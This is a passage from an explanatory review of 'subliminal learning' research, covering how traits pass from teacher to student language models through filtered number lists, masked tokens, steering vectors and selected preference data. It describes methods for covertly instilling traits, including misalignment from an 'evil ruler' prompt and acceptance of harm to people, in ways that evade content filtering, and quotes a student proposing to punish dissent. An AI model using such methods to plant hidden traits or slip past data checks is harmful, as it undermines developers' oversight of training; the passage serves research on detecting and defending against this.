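The guarantee also assumes plain gradient descent, but most of these experiments use Adam, an optimiser that rescales the update for each weight separately. Adam's first step is about the same size for every weight, which can break the guarantee. If δ in the example were (−3, 2), plain gradient descent would still give Δ = (1, 2) and an inner product of 1, but equal steps of (1, 1) would give −1. The digit result does not depend on Adam, since Madl obtained the same pattern with plain gradient descent.

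### Which layers have to match

The theorem shows that a shared starting point helps, but not that transfer requires one. Brockers and colleagues tested whether it does by randomly reinitializing parts of the student before training. Their standard network had two hidden layers of 256 units each, and they ran every condition 20 times.

| Part of the student redrawn | Effect on digit recognition |
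|---|---|
| None | Approaches the teacher's accuracy as auxiliary outputs are added |
| One or both hidden layers | Weaker, but recovers with enough auxiliary outputs |
| Auxiliary output layer | Mostly disappears |
| Class output layer | Stays at chance with any number of auxiliary outputs |

In the most favourable setting, the students had hidden layers with new random weights, 500 auxiliary outputs and 5 million noise images. The researchers also froze the teacher's class layer and the student's auxiliary layer. The students averaged 96.8% accuracy on digits, against 96.9% for their teachers.

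The auxiliary layer multiplies the 256 values in the last hidden layer by a fixed matrix. If teacher and student use the same matrix, the student can match the teacher's auxiliary outputs only by producing similar hidden values, at least in the combinations that the matrix computes. Ten outputs determine ten such combinations, while five hundred are enough to determine all 256 values, so in the most favourable setting the student is effectively copying the teacher's last hidden layer. This helps explain the high accuracy, although it is still surprising that hidden values learned on noise carry over to digits.

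The student's untrained class layer can classify digits from those hidden values because the teacher's class layer hardly changes direction during training. Brockers and colleagues argue that it turns so little because the hidden values for each digit move towards the direction the layer already assigns to that digit. If the student's class layer is reinitialised at random, its labels no longer correspond to the teacher's. Average accuracy must then be exactly chance, even if the student has copied the hidden values perfectly, though a single run can exceed 20% by luck.

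Transfer can occur even when the teacher's and student's hidden layers have different designs. With only the output layers in common, students with one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher learned some of its skill, as did a convolutional student trained by a fully connected teacher with about as many weights. These students did better than chance but far worse than their teachers. The convolutional student did better with smoothly varying noise than with independent random pixels. Transfer also depended on the student's capacity. A student with a very narrow first layer could not match the teacher, and one with a very wide first layer fitted the noise without learning anything that carried over to digits.

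More noise images can partly make up for having few auxiliary outputs. When teacher and student shared all their starting weights, the student reached about 83% accuracy with a single auxiliary output, given enough noise images. With only 1,000 noise images in each pass, accuracy levelled off at about 29% however many outputs the researchers added.

Starting from the same weights is not sufficient either. When Brockers and colleagues made the last hidden layer very wide, the teacher stayed accurate but the student's accuracy collapsed. This happened mainly because the student's auxiliary layer drifted during training, and freezing that layer greatly slowed the decline.

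### The dispute over shared starting weights

Li and colleagues nevertheless call shared initialisation "a strict prerequisite". In their version of the digit experiment, students that shared the teacher's starting weights reached 75.2%, while those with different starting weights reached 9.5%. Madl also found that transfer fell to chance when the starting weights differed.

These results conflict less than their wording suggests. A comparison of students that share the teacher's initialization with students that have a different one cannot separate the effect of the hidden layers from that of the output layers, and Brockers and colleagues also predict failure when the output layers do not match. Both studies place the learning in the hidden layers. Li and colleagues' student still reached 73.1% when they trained only its hidden layers, but it stayed at chance when they trained only its auxiliary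 layer.

The evidence therefore counts against the strict claim that hidden layers must start out the same. The older rule is still a good practical guide for small networks, because two independently initialised networks would not have matching output layers by chance.

### How far this carries over to language models

A language model has one output layer, with a row of weights for each token, and uses it to produce both numbers and animal names. Brockers and colleagues suggest that the rows for number tokens might act as the auxiliary outputs and the rows for trait tokens as the class outputs. They have not tested this, but two models fine-tuned from the same base do start with identical rows.

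The comparison works best when the student trains on the teacher's full probabilities. Li and colleagues point out that a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens while the last hidden layer has only a few thousand values, so the output layer loses almost none of their information. A student in the number experiment gets far less information, only one sampled token at each position, but very little may be enough. Li and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B to match a cat-loving teacher on a few of its 3,584 hidden values, chosen at random. With two to five values, the students named the cat in 50 to 63% of answers, compared with about 3% without a biased teacher. With one value, the rate was about 6%.

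Madl tested the output layer more directly. A teacher made from Pythia-410M strongly favoured one token, such as "seven". On random text, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every token except that one. The probability of the excluded token rose from almost zero to 0.53 in a student with the same base model, and to an average of 0.58 in students made from RedPajama-3B, a separately trained model with the same tokenizer. This is probably because the output rows for "six", "seven" and "eight" resemble one another in both models, so learning to favour "six" and "eight" also raises the probability of "seven". When Madl edited the Pythia student's row for the excluded token to remove this resemblance, the token's probability fell below 0.001.

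This supports the idea that similar output layers can substitute for a shared starting point. It is also a much easier case than owls and numbers, since the student trained directly on tokens related to the missing one. When Madl used number sequences to pass on a favourite digit, the digit's probability reached only about 0.017. Students also picked up a habit of agreeing with users' false claims, and this transfer hardly depended on the related output rows. Output layers may still partly explain why number sequences usually fail to carry traits between model families.

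In language models, "initialisation" can mean the weights at the start of fine-tuning, which are those of the base model, or the random weights from which the base model was trained. The theorem concerns the weights at the start of fine-tuning, but Tang and colleagues also varied the random weights. Among Pythia pairs that began with the same random weights but read their training data in different orders, 47% of students beat every control, with a median gain of 6 points among those that did. With different random weights and the same order of data, the figures were 16% and 1.9 points. Sharing random weights brought no such advantage in OLMo, where 37% of students beat every control when the pair shared only the random weights, and 48% did when it shared only the training data. None of these pairs had the same weights when fine-tuning began, so the theorem does not explain their transfer.

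*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) defends the stricter view. It argues that a teacher producing numbers behaves much like a random network, so the link between its preference and its numbers arises by chance from its particular weights. This would explain why transfer is usually far stronger when the teacher and student come from the same model, but the stricter view conflicts with the results from Pythia and OLMo if it is treated as an absolute rule.

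A shared base model does not ensure strong transfer. Tang and colleagues repeated the number experiment with versions of Pythia-160M saved at different points in its original training, using the same version for teacher and student each time. Transfer was weak in the early versions and rose sharply only in later ones, although the theorem applies equally to every version and even the early teachers had acquired a near-perfect preference for their animal.

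Experiments with plain gradient descent, the setting closest to the theorem, have also given mixed results. Blank and colleagues found no transfer in language models with 7 to 8 billion weights, although the students fitted the teacher's data about as well as those trained with Adam. Tang and colleagues found transfer in Pythia-160M, even when they trained every weight, but they needed a much higher learning rate than with Adam.

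## Which tokens and examples carry the signal

The one-step theorem treats the training data as a whole, so it doesn't show which numbers in a list matter. Knowing that would help a developer decide what to remove and narrow down the explanations for how a list of numbers can change a model's favourite animal.

### Token entanglement

In an early proposal, *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues suggested that some pairs of tokens, such as "owl" and "087", are "entangled", meaning that raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other.

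The reasoning starts from the output layer. If u_i is the row of weights for token i and h is the list of values in the last hidden layer, then

logit of token i = u_i · h

If the rows for "owl" and "087" point in similar directions, a change in h that favours "owl" will usually favour "087" as well. Zur and colleagues argue that some overlap is unavoidable because the rows cannot all be at right angles to one another when a model has many more tokens than hidden values. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

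Subliminal learning would then take three steps. First, the instruction to love owls raises the probability of "owl" even while the teacher is writing numbers. Second, this raises the probability of "087", so that number appears slightly more often in the lists. Third, the student learns to give "087" a higher probability, which also raises the probability of "owl".

The size of the vocabulary does little to explain why unrelated tokens would overlap. Qwen2.5-7B's last hidden layer has 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine of only about 0.017, which leaves room for every token to have an unembedding row almost at right angles to the others. If the rows for "owl" and "087" overlap by much more than that, the cause is something in the model's training rather than a lack of space, so the overlap has to be measured.

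Zur and colleagues tested the idea through prompting alone. They told Qwen2.5-7B that it loved owls, asked for its favourite animal, and found the number to which it gave the highest probability as an answer. They then reversed the experiment by telling the model that it loved the number 087. The probability of "owl" had started at 1%, and "owl" became one of the five most likely answers. Telling the model that it loved the number 23 had the largest effect, which was to raise the probability of "cat" from 1% to 90%.

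This prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals, whereas subliminal learning had worked for 7 of the 18 in the original study. Bears, cats and penguins succeeded in both, and bulls, dogs and lions failed in both. Zur and colleagues searched the original study's number lists and found that, for most animals, the entangled numbers were more common in lists from the teacher that preferred that animal than in lists from other teachers. Both results fit the proposal, but they are correlations and don't show that the student learned its preference from those particular numbers.

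Their most direct test changed how the teacher's numbers were sampled. Entangled numbers usually have low probabilities, so a teacher that never produces unlikely tokens should transmit less. With GPT-4.1 nano, excluding every token with probability below 5% cut the success rate for owls from 60% to about 28%. Unlikely tokens therefore seem to contribute, but nearly half the effect remained without them.

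### Does the output layer explain the prompting effect?

Later work confirmed the prompting effect but cast doubt on the explanation. In *Mechanisms of Subliminal Learning*, a student project, Boonbandansook, Chooi and colleagues raised a model's probability of naming a particular animal from 1% to 93% by prompting it with an ordinary decimal number. When they wrote the same number in Roman, Chinese and Thai numerals, the probability reached 75%, 71% and 34% respectively. These numerals use different tokens, so overlap between one number token and one animal token cannot be the whole explanation. The model seems to connect the animal partly with the number itself, however it is written.

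In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) measured the overlap directly for 18 animals and 1,110 number tokens. The similarity between an animal's row and a number's row correlated with how strongly a love of that number favoured the animal, with an average correlation of 0.188 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.108 in the 70B version. Even the higher correlation would account for less than 4% of the variation.

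Two small Qwen3 models, which split numbers into separate digits, showed no positive association between animals and three-digit numbers. Velmurugan found a positive correlation of up to 0.233 when pooling one-, two- and three-digit numbers and averaging the score per token, but it disappeared once the number of digits was taken into account.

Velmurugan also tested where in the network the answer is determined. Velmurugan ran a model on two prompts that named different favourite numbers, then copied the hidden values at the answer position from one run into the other, halfway through the network. In the 70B model, the final animal scores mostly followed the copied values, with a coefficient of 0.77 (1 would mean they followed them completely). In the 8B model, the coefficient was 0.04. So in the larger model, the number has largely determined the animal well before the output layer.

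Madl showed that tokens are still entangled in the output layer by leaving the token "seven" out of a student's training. Company names left out in the same way still rose to an average probability of 0.40. Removing the similarity between the output layer's rows stopped such leaks, while random edits to the layer did not. But "six" and "eight" are much more closely related to "seven" than "087" is to "owl".

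### Divergence tokens

According to Blank and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues tested the entanglement account and found that students still acquired the trait when trained only on tokens not entangled with it. Velmurugan cites the same work as evidence against a related idea, that a student needs enough samples to reconstruct the teacher's probabilities for unlikely tokens. Entanglement may still contribute to transfer, but it isn't required.

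Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the signal to a small minority of positions, which they called divergence tokens. Suppose an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher both continue the list "378, 232". At most positions, both teachers have the same most likely token. At a few, the owl teacher's most likely token is, say, 4 and the cat teacher's is 7. If each teacher always writes its most likely token, only these few positions give any information about which teacher wrote the list.

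Researchers can test whether such positions matter by masking them, so that the student still reads the tokens there as context but is not trained to predict them. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* applied masking to a different trait, a preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice questions. The bias passed to students in seven of eight models, with shifts of up to about 10 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking the divergence tokens cut the shift to a quarter of its size, and the remaining shift was within the range of random variation.

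The same study found that the geometry of the output layer predicted which letters transferred most strongly. The two accounts are therefore compatible. Divergence tokens are where the teachers' data differ, and entanglement may affect what else changes when a student learns to predict them. However, answer letters are a favourable case for entanglement because each is a single token.

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) looked for divergence tokens in ordinary text. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people for the sake of an operational goal and another to avoid them. Both teachers answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. Students trained on those answers moved towards their teacher's attitude to harm. This is probably subtle generalisation, not subliminal learning in the strict sense, because the answers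 were readable prose and the students had different base models from their teachers.

The two teachers' most likely tokens differed at only about 2% of positions. For each teacher, Tang and Yen trained one student without those positions and another without the same number of randomly chosen positions. The table shows the percentage-point gap between how often the two teachers' students avoided harm.

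| Student | Nothing masked | Random positions masked | Divergence tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 27.1 | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 | 26.1 | 9.5 |

Compared with random masking, masking the divergence tokens (2% of the text) removed 28% of the gap in Qwen and 64% in Granite, with no significant loss of accuracy on the science questions. In Qwen, nearly all of the change came from the student of the harm-avoiding teacher.

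One likely reason is that the definition considers only each teacher's most likely token. If one teacher assigns a token a probability of 90% and the other assigns it 55%, the position doesn't count as a divergence, but the difference would still show up in the data over thousands of sampled answers. So the 2% is best understood as the part of the signal that is easiest to locate.

A reader could not have picked out these positions, because the forty most common divergence tokens for each teacher were mostly function words, punctuation and formatting marks, and none concerned harm or safety. The word "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and never in the other teacher's. Deleting every "how" would be a crude remedy, since most uses are not divergence tokens.

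Tang and Yen found a lower share of divergence tokens than Schrodi and colleagues found in number sequences. They suggest that the teacher's bias has more room to affect a list of arbitrary numbers than a worked solution, where most of the words are constrained.

### Random numbers and no teacher

The experiments so far all compare data from teachers with different traits. Long and Paulo used no teacher. They took 19,990 prompts asking for more numbers and filled the replies with uniformly random numbers from 0 to 999. These data cannot contain a preference, so any change in the student's favourite animal must come from how the researchers used the numbers.

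They first trained a student on all the numbers. For each number in the data, they then estimated how training on it would affect the student's answer, using the same first-order reasoning as the one-step theorem:

influence = g · q

Here g is the direction in which training on that number moves the weights, and q is the direction that makes the target animal more likely relative to 16 others. A positive score means training on the number favours the animal. Finally, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the same lists, with some of the numbers masked. For each animal and each way of masking, they averaged the results of five training runs.

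Llama-3.2-1B originally named the elephant in 17% of its answers. When Long and Paulo masked the 27% of numbers least favourable to elephants, the rate rose to 80%. When they masked the same share of the most favourable numbers, it fell to almost zero. Random masking left it at 18 to 21%. The same method raised the rate for cats from 2% to 54%, lions from 13% to 47% and wolves from 4% to 45%. It had much less effect on animals the model rarely names. Snakes, dragons and orangutans reached only 6 to 8%, and the rate for polar bears barely changed.

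This suggests that ordinary numbers shift a student's preferences in many directions, and the shifts roughly cancel when the student trains on all the numbers. Masking upsets this balance. A teacher that writes some numbers more often than others could upset it too, although nobody has shown that a real teacher favours the numbers that Long and Paulo's scores pick out. Removing the most extreme quarter of the data also changes it far more than the slight biases researchers have found in teachers' lists.

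The signal was spread across many numbers. Long and Paulo ranked the numbers by influence, divided them into ten equal groups, and masked one group at a time. The elephant rate rose steadily across the ranking, from 1% when they masked the most favourable tenth to 50% when they masked the least favourable. Masking a group near the middle gave about the same rate as masking numbers at random. This does not contradict the work on divergence tokens, which measures where two teachers' data differ. Influence measures each number's effect on the student, and a number can have an effect even if every teacher would have written it.

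The timing of the scores also mattered. Scores from the original model, before any training on numbers, raised the elephant rate to only about 25 to 28%, though they still worked well for lowering it. A number's influence therefore seems to change as the student learns, as expected from an approximation that is exact only for small steps.

The useful numbers differed between models, even between those trained with the same recipe but different random seeds and data orders. This variation supports the view that links between numbers and animals are mostly accidents of a model's particular weights, and it fits the weak transfer of number sequences between models. The method worked best in models that represent a multi-digit number as one token. Long and Paulo describe the work as preliminary and say they are unsure why the method works.

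### Selecting examples from ordinary data

If choosing among random numbers can change a model's preference, choosing among ordinary training examples might too. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for doing this called logit-linear selection.

Their starting point is a preference dataset, in which each prompt p comes with a chosen response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. Developers use such data to teach a model which answers people like better. The researcher writes a system prompt s that describes the target trait and gives each pair the score

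w = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

The first bracket is the model's preference for the chosen response with the trait prompt, and the second is its preference without it. Suppose that with the prompt the log-probabilities are −10 for the chosen response and −11 for the rejected one, and that without it they are −12 and −11.5. Then

w = [−10 − (−11)] − [−12 − (−11.5)] = 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5

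Without the prompt, the model gives the rejected response a slightly higher probability than the chosen one. Adding the prompt reverses this order and multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen response by e^1.5, or about 4.5. The prompt makes both responses more probable, but the score measures only how much more it raises the log-probability of the chosen one.

The researcher keeps the highest-scoring pairs and trains a student on them without the system prompt. According to Stanford's slides on the method, *Subliminal Effects* (2026), the procedure also adjusts the scores for length and discards pairs with negative scores. The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one while limiting how far the student moves from its starting point. The researcher chooses which pairs stay in the dataset but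 doesn't write or edit any responses.

### Why many weak examples add up

The method relies on an assumption called log-linearity:

log P(r | p, s) ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(p, r)⟩

Here φ turns a system prompt into a list of numbers, ψ does the same for a prompt and its response, and the angle brackets denote the inner product of the two lists. The log-probabilities form a huge table with a row for every system prompt and a column for every pair of prompt and response. Log-linearity means that on the order of 10,000 underlying patterns can reproduce most of this table.

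Under this assumption, adding the trait prompt has the same kind of effect on every response, described by the vector v = φ(s) − φ(∅), where ∅ is the empty system prompt. The score of a pair becomes

w ≈ ⟨v, ψ(p, r⁺) − ψ(p, r⁻)⟩

so it measures how far the difference between the two responses points in the direction of the trait. Most pairs have nothing to do with owls, but almost every pair will point slightly towards or away from the owl direction by chance. If the average push towards the trait were 0.05 and the random scatter were 1, a single pair would reveal almost nothing. Over 10,000 pairs the pushes would add up to 500, while the scatter would grow only to about 100.

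*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026), a set of lecture notes on this work, derives the owl experiment as a special case. The teacher samples its lists under the owl prompt, so they are, on average, more probable with that prompt than without it. The lists therefore tend to point towards v without any selection. Aden-Ali and colleagues use preference data because the responses in supervised datasets often all point in some other direction, whereas the differences between paired responses point in more varied directions.

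*Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) supports this argument with a theorem. If log-linearity approximately holds and training does not change ψ, then training a student on the selected pairs shifts its preferences in a way that correlates with the shift the trait prompt would have caused. The theorem guarantees this correlation only on the pairs in the data, so it does not guarantee that the student will talk about owls.

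In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption on number sequences for eight model-trait pairs. Three patterns reproduced at least 99.3% of the variation in their tables of log-probabilities, but this overstates the fit because most of the variation reflects how probable each sequence is under any prompt. After the researchers subtracted this baseline, three patterns captured 72.5 to 90.3% of the remaining variation, and five captured 84.9 to 95.1%. The assumption looks like a good approximation, at least for tables built from a modest set of prompts.

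Liu and colleagues also found that scores predict the effect of training much better for groups of examples than for single ones. They scored individual number lists in a similar way and compared the scores with how far training moved the student towards the trait. The correlations were between 0.05 and 0.27 for a single training step on one list, and between 0.77 and 0.85 for students trained for 200 steps on groups of lists with similar scores. Some of this increase is automatic because averaging over groups always removes noise, but one would also expect it if many small effects add up.

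### What the selected examples did

Aden-Ali and colleagues applied the method to Tulu 2.5, a public preference dataset for training helpful assistants. They scored the pairs with OLMo2-7B-Instruct, removed examples directly related to the target, and kept the top tenth. They tried three kinds of behaviour.

In the animal experiments, the system prompt told the model to mention the chosen animal in everything it wrote, and the researchers removed every example that mentioned it. They then asked the student ten general-knowledge questions, 100 times each, and counted the answers that mentioned the animal. This is a more demanding test than asking for a favourite animal, because the questions don't call for an animal in the answer. One student, asked about personal budgeting, compared large unexpected bills to an "elephant in the bushes".

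In the language experiments, the prompt told the model to reply only in one language, such as Spanish, and the researchers kept only English examples. A student trained on the selected pairs still replied in the target language. In the misalignment experiments, the prompt described an evil ruler who wanted to subordinate humanity, and a judge model counted the misaligned answers. When asked how it would handle challenges to its authority as a king, one student proposed punishing dissent harshly and rewriting public narratives.

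The language experiment used OLMo2-7B-Instruct as both selector and student. In the animal and misalignment experiments, the researchers also trained other models on the pairs OLMo selected, and *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* reports that the effects persisted across architectures. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* later used the method for flattery and misalignment. Students trained on the selected pairs showed more of the target trait than either the original model or students trained on random pairs, so the increase came from the selection and not from preference training in general.

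How covert these effects are depends on the behaviour. The language result is hard to attribute to missed examples, because English-only data cannot contain replies in Spanish. Misalignment has no comparable marker to filter by, and the pairs that an evil-ruler prompt favours may include answers that sound slightly more domineering. A careful reader might notice this tendency across the whole selection, even if it was not apparent in any single pair. The transfer of these effects between models also suggests subtle generalisation.

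The theory does not easily explain this contrast. Syla and Li also assume that ψ is approximately the same in different models, so a selection made with OLMo should work on other models. Taken literally, this assumption implies that an owl teacher's number lists should work on other models too, but they usually transfer weakly or not at all. Models may represent ordinary sentences similarly but arbitrary numbers differently. Long and Paulo's finding that the useful numbers vary between models is consistent with this, but no experiment has compared ψ for the two kinds of data.

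### What location leaves unexplained

Filtering by meaning fails because the influential material can be a digit, a comma or the word "how", and because an example may matter only through its small contribution to a large total. Masking the influential positions may help, since Tang and Yen reduced transfer by masking 2% of the text. But they could find that 2% only because they had two teachers with opposite traits to compare. A developer who has one teacher and does not know what trait to look for has no obvious second teacher to compare it with, and a different choice of second teacher would pick out different positions.

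Blank and colleagues object that entangled and divergence tokens show where the signal is but not how training turns it into a trait. A student could learn to predict a teacher's slightly unusual numbers by adjusting only the probabilities of those numbers. Nief and colleagues describe acquiring the teacher's preference as an alternative solution to the same prediction task, but the results on location don't explain why training would arrive at that solution. They also don't explain well why a preference for cats transfers so much more readily than one for dogs. Zur and colleagues suggest that some animals have no strongly entangled number, but Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer can occur without entangled numbers. Blank and colleagues instead examine the student's activations and find that training on the numbers installs a steering vector much like the one the teacher's system prompt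 produces.

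## The internal direction that the student learns

As a language model processes a text, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Unlike the weights, activations change with every text. In Qwen2.5-7B, the list has 3,584 entries and passes through 28 layers. Each layer takes the list as input and adds its own output to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and the output layer turns its final value into logits.

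Because each layer works by adding to the residual stream, a researcher can add something to it as well. A steering vector v is a fixed list of 3,584 numbers, which the researcher adds at some strength α while the model runs:

h ← h + αv

One common way to find such a vector is to run the model on requests that include an instruction to talk like a pirate, run it again on the same requests without the instruction, and subtract the second run's average activations from the first's. Adding the difference to the model's activations often makes it talk like a pirate without the instruction.

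Blank and colleagues argue that a vector of this kind explains most of subliminal learning. In their account, a system prompt about owls affects the teacher much as a steering vector would, and training on the teacher's numbers leads the student to produce a similar vector on its own. The account would also fill a gap in the one-step theorem, which does not strictly cover prompted teachers. Adding a fixed vector is the same as changing a constant term in the network, so a prompt that acts like a vector also acts like a small change in the weights.

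### Measuring the teacher's and the student's vectors

Blank and colleagues define the two vectors as average differences in activations:

v_teacher = average over x of [ h_base(trait prompt, x) − h_base(neutral prompt, x) ]

v_student = average over x of [ h_student(neutral prompt, x) − h_base(neutral prompt, x) ]

Here x is a request for numbers, and h is the activation at the marker that opens the model's reply. The teacher's vector measures how the trait prompt changes h when the weights are fixed, and the student's vector measures how training changes h when the prompt is fixed. Both are measured when the model is about to write numbers, not when it is talking about owls.

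The researchers compare the vectors by their cosine,

cos(v_teacher, v_student) = ⟨v_teacher, v_student⟩ / (‖v_teacher‖ ‖v_student‖)

which they averaged over all layers and tracked for the first 1,000 training steps.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, with rank-8 LoRA and 10,000 lists of numbers per trait. A judge model removed any list that might allude to the trait, such as one containing a 9 (for a cat's nine lives) or the character codes that spell "cat". Some traits were styles of speech. One student, trained only on numbers from a pirate teacher, described its typical day as "Arrr, plundering, drinking, map-reading".

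The cosine rose steadily during training for every trait, but stayed at about 0.1 for a control student trained on a neutral teacher's numbers. The vectors for different traits also overlap because they all come from requests for numbers, so the researchers subtracted the average across traits from each one. The teacher's and student's vectors for the same trait still had a high cosine, while those for different traits were nearly at right angles. This second check is more convincing because it rules out a general effect of training on prompted teachers' numbers.

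### Four tests of cause and effect

The student could acquire an aligned vector as a by-product of something else that produces the trait, so Blank and colleagues intervened on the vectors directly, with two interventions in the student and two in the teacher.

They computed v_student from 1,024 requests for numbers and added it to the base model, which had never trained on the teacher's data. The base model then showed the trait significantly more often. Next, they took a trained student and replaced its activation along this direction with the base model's. If u is v_student scaled to length 1, the replacement is

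h ← h − ⟨h, u⟩u + ⟨h_base, u⟩u

This replacement changes only the component along u. Setting that component to zero instead could have pushed the activations outside their normal range. The replacement removed more than half of the trait behaviour.

The other two tests changed how the teacher wrote its numbers. In one, the researchers kept the teacher's trait prompt but removed v_teacher from its activations as it wrote. Students trained on these numbers acquired almost none of the trait. In the other, the researchers steered the teacher with v_teacher instead of giving it a trait prompt, and students trained on its numbers acquired the trait. Across several LoRA settings in Qwen, students of steered teachers named the cat about 20 times as often as the base model did.

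The main tests covered three random seeds, and the additional ones used 500 answers per condition. The same pattern appeared when the carrier was code, and when a Llama teacher with a preference for tigers paraphrased ordinary text. It also appeared with a teacher that had been given a preference for cats by fine-tuning on 400 questions and answers. Transfer from that teacher was weaker, and the student named the cat in 19.2% of answers after nine passes over the data. Adding the student's vector to the base model reproduced 58% of the preference, and removing it from the student eliminated over 80%.

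These results are strong evidence that the vector matters, but it doesn't explain all of the transfer. Removing the teacher's vector stopped nearly all transfer, while replacing the student's left up to half of the trait in place, so the student must also have learned something that the average difference misses. Blank and colleagues write in the abstract on the conference website that a single vector mediates subliminal learning, but elsewhere they say "primarily", which fits their results better. "Single" also needs some qualification, because they chose the layer and strength separately for each test, and in Qwen they took v_teacher from layer 23 for steering and from layer 20 for removal.

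A student would learn the vector because it helps to predict the teacher's numbers, which is all the student's training rewards. Blank and colleagues added v_teacher to the base model at the marker before the reply and measured how well the model predicted a cat-loving teacher's numbers. The average loss per token fell from 0.727 to 0.682. With the actual cat prompt in place, it would have fallen to about 0.586, so adding the vector at this position gives only about a third of the prompt's reduction in loss.

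Nief and colleagues found a similar concentration in the student's weights. Any weight matrix can be split into components, each of which responds to one pattern in the input and produces output along one direction. In students with a LoRA rank below 64, the largest component of each LoRA correction alone recovered most of the effect. Such a component differs slightly from a constant vector because the size of its output depends on the input.

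### Vectors with no meaning also transfer

If training copies a teacher's vector, it should also copy vectors unrelated to animals. Blank and colleagues call this process steering vector distillation. They gave teachers vectors for happiness, pirate speech, Shakespearean language, nature and conciseness, as well as random vectors, and generated 100,000 lists of numbers with each vector.

In every case, the student's activations shifted towards the teacher's vector, with a cosine similarity above 0.5 within 1,000 steps. The student's behaviour changed recognisably only when the vector had a clear effect on the base model's behaviour. Vectors for baby talk and Gen-Z slang, which barely changed how the teacher spoke, passed to the student but did not make it speak that way. So a student can learn pirate speech from numbers that contain no reference to pirates, provided the numbers reflect a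 vector that produces pirate speech when the model answers ordinary questions.

Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, obtained similar results with steered teachers, using Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama and Phi models and, as traits, nine animals and eight whole sentences. They trained each steering vector to make the model give a chosen answer, then added it to a range of the teacher's layers. The student's activations shifted towards the vector mainly in those layers, and when they moved the range, the shift moved with it. Subtracting the vector from the teacher generally shifted the student the opposite way. Students also gave a higher probability to sentences such as "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple", though they rarely generated them.

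The steering-vector account does not extend to the digit-recognition experiment. In a small network, the nearest equivalent of learning a steering vector is training only the biases (the constant terms) and freezing all other weights. When Blank and colleagues did this, the student's accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing. The constant vector therefore seems to be specific to language models, though one theory of why imitation transfers traits may still cover both kinds of network.

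### Predicting which traits transfer

A preference for cats transfers much more readily than one for raccoons. Blank and colleagues suggest this is because the raccoon prompt produces a vector with little effect on what the model says, so a student can copy the vector perfectly and still not name raccoons.

They tested this with 16 animals. For each one, they steered the base model with v_teacher and recorded how often it named the animal, then separately trained a student on the prompted teacher's numbers. In Qwen, the steered model's rate of naming each animal had a correlation of 0.752 with the student's. Steering never made the model name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, the four animals for which the preference failed to transfer. The results were similar in OLMo and Llama. The peacock looked like an exception at first because steering worked well but the preference didn't transfer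 until the student was trained for longer.

Steering too strongly can make a model name the animal in response to any question, even one asking for its least favourite animal. In the OLMo and Llama tests, the researchers therefore counted only steering strengths at which the model named the animal in fewer than 10% of answers to such negative questions.

The prediction is useful because it requires no training, although it requires knowing the trait. It is weaker evidence for the mechanism than the tests that add or remove the vector. If a model is hard to shift towards calling the frog its favourite animal, steering and subliminal learning will both be less effective, whether or not they work in the same way.

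### Why one model's vector does not help another

Adding a cat vector to a model makes it mention cats when it answers ordinary questions, and a cat vector in another model should do much the same. When the model writes numbers, the vector also shifts their probabilities, in ways that depend on accidental features of that model's weights. Filtering removes any mention of cats from the data but leaves these shifts. A different model's cat vector would shift its numbers differently, so learning that vector would not help the model imitate the teacher's lists.

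To test this explanation, Blank and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo 3 7B with four animal traits and six emotions. Each model wrote text under the trait prompts, and the researchers measured how much each model's own vector for the trait improved its predictions of that text:

improvement = (loss without vector − loss with vector) / loss without vector

The vectors reliably helped a model predict its own numbers. OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers, as the explanation implies. But they had no effect on how well it predicted Qwen's ordinary text, where a shared meaning should have helped. This suggests the models differ in more than their accidental links to numbers.

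Two versions of OLMo 3 7B, one for general instructions and one for extended reasoning, fit the explanation better. A vector from either version helped predict the other's text. The general version's vectors reduced the loss by 61.3% on ordinary text written by that version and by 57.3% on text from the reasoning version. The benefit across versions was smaller for numbers but still positive.

The researchers also trained Qwen students on OLMo's numbers and OLMo students on Qwen's. No student's rate for cats, dogs or tigers rose more than 1.3 percentage points above its starting rate. The preference also failed to transfer between models of different sizes in the same family. Numbers from a Qwen2.5-7B with a preference for cats raised the cat rate from 2.0% to 67.7% in students of the same size, but changed it by between −3.7 and +0.7 points in students with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 14 billion weights.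 The researchers measured these rates by counting answers, so they could have missed the very small changes in probability that Tang and colleagues found between different models.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* provides separate evidence that accidental links matter. It added random noise to the weights of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, then used the same noisy copy of each model as both teacher and student. Noise should obscure a meaningful connection between cats and certain numbers but create more accidental ones. Transfer increased by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama, over ten random seeds. The paper tried only one version of the test, and noise might have made the models easier to influence in some other way.

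### How training finds the vector

Blank and colleagues compared the gradients from 1,024 number examples by a cat-loving teacher with those from a neutral teacher's examples. The difference pointed slightly towards the teacher's vector, v_teacher, so each training step on the numbers moves the student a little towards that vector.

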